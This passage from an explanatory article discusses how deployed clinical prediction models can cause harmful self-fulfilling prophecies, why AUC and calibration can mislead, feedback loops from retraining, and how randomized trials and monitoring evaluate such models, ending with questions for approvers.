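Even a careful approval relies on records from before anyone used the model. Once doctors act on its predictions, they change the outcomes that later tests measure. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months, and it uses a model to predict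 survival from how fast the tumor is growing.

The next table uses invented numbers. In this example, radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumors but doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted survival | 60% | 40% |
| Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
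| Radiotherapy under the new policy | Yes | No |
| Survival under the new policy | 60% | 20% |

The model leads the hospital to stop treating exactly the patients who benefit from treatment, and 200 more of them die within six months. Yet its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because tumor growth now differs more between survivors and the patients who died. Before the change, 60% of survivors and 40% of the patients who died had slow-growing tumors. Afterward, the shares are 75% and 33%. For a model with only two possible predictions, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 even when the treatment's effect was not extreme.

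The asthma error would lower the AUC instead. If the invented hospital used the original pneumonia model to send its asthmatic patients home, and the other patients' death rate stayed the same, the AUC would fall from 0.521 to 0.461. Someone monitoring the AUC would see the drop, but only after many more asthmatic patients had died.

Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news therefore depends on how the hospital uses the model and what it did before.

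| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

These results hold for a model with one yes-or-no feature, when the mix of patients stays the same and doctors previously treated everyone alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer them as a way to look for past harm and do not recommend relying on them to evaluate new models.

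### Why unchanged calibration can be bad news

In the radiotherapy example, calibration does reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But a hospital that required calibration to stay the same would also reject models that help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it has no effect on the outcome. If the same prediction is correct under both the old and new treatments, then for each group of patients either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference.

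The claim that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If radiotherapy had no effect on anyone's survival, the new policy would leave survival unchanged but spare 1,000 people the side effects of radiotherapy. The result is also less clear-cut when the model uses more features, because it could help some patients and harm others with the same predicted risk, and the two effects could cancel out.

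A hospital can use a gap in calibration to estimate the effect of using the model. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines studies that use a model to estimate how patients on a new treatment would have fared under standard care. For the patients with fast-growing tumors, the difference between 20% and 40% is the estimated effect of withdrawing radiotherapy. The estimate is right only if the model predicts well for those patients and nothing else changed in the meantime.

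### Feedback loops in intensive care

Retraining a model on new data can make its harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 0% for similar patients. Even if ECMO has improved in the meantime, the records can't show it because no similar patient received it.

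Conversely, a successful model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent it with fluids and steroids. The prediction then counts as a false alarm. The more often doctors succeed, the less accurate the model looks, and the hospital may abandon it or retrain it to predict lower risk. In a review, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, falling accuracy may be a sign of success. Van Amsterdam co-wrote the review, so it is not independent support for the radiotherapy argument.

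Ordinary monitoring is often too crude to distinguish these cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that clinicians often check models by hand, at irregular intervals, using average performance, which can hide changes in particular groups. A hospital can instead keep a group of patients on standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this approach as a source of unbiased data for retraining, but difficult to carry out. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that shows only whether predictions change outcomes, so the hospital would still need to find out whether any change was for the better.

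### What a randomized comparison can show

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all patients in both groups. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive six months where doctors used the model, compared with 50% elsewhere. The comparison needs no assumptions about who received treatment or why. It also includes the effects of doctors ignoring or misunderstanding the model. Monitoring a single hospital over time can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes, such as a new drug or a milder flu season.

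Study design can affect whether software alerts for sudden kidney injury appear to help patients. According to the trial report *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies found better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter hospital stays. Three randomized trials were less favorable, and one of them found more deaths with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. The alerts were associated with more dialysis and more consultations with kidney specialists, but not with fewer deaths. These alerts react to changes in creatinine and needn't involve machine learning, but a learned model could also change what doctors do without helping patients.

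Some trials have found clear benefits. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, doctors received alerts about patients whose heart tracings a model classified as high-risk. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. The researchers don't fully know how the alerts reduced these deaths, though high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care.

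A trial can support using a model that relies on traces of past care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that calculates risk from how often and when nurses check on a patient. In a cluster-randomized trial, patients whose care teams saw the scores had a 35.6% lower risk of death. The scores alert the rest of the team to a nurse's worry, and the team is likely to respond with more care. The same reliance on nurses' checks would be dangerous in a model that sent patients home because no nurse had examined them yet. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore advises hospitals to check that the clues behind a model's performance will exist when they need the prediction.

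Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date, and that results from one hospital may not apply to another. An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a model lowered the death rate of the invented hospital's 9,000 patients without asthma from 11% to 9%, but sent asthmatic patients home. Total deaths would fall from 1,055 to 1,010, and the trial would look like a success even though deaths among asthmatic patients had tripled. Researchers should name such groups before the trial begins and make sure it includes enough patients from each.

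When it is impractical to withhold a model from some wards for a whole trial, researchers can randomize *when* each ward starts using it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a trial at several hospitals.

### Questions for the approver

1. What decision will the prediction inform, and does the model predict the risk that this decision requires?
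2. Whose recommended care does the repair change, and has a doctor looked at their records?
3. What evidence from outside the model supports each new value, and whom would it harm if it were wrong?
4. Which surprising patterns did the editors remove, and what would show that one of them was real?
5. How well do the predictions match the outcomes of patients who went without the treatment?
6. How many false alarms will the hospital accept to avoid one missed case, and who decided that?
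7. Which groups will the hospital follow after deployment, and what will it compare them with?
8. What result would lead the hospital to withdraw the model, and could a successful model produce the same result?
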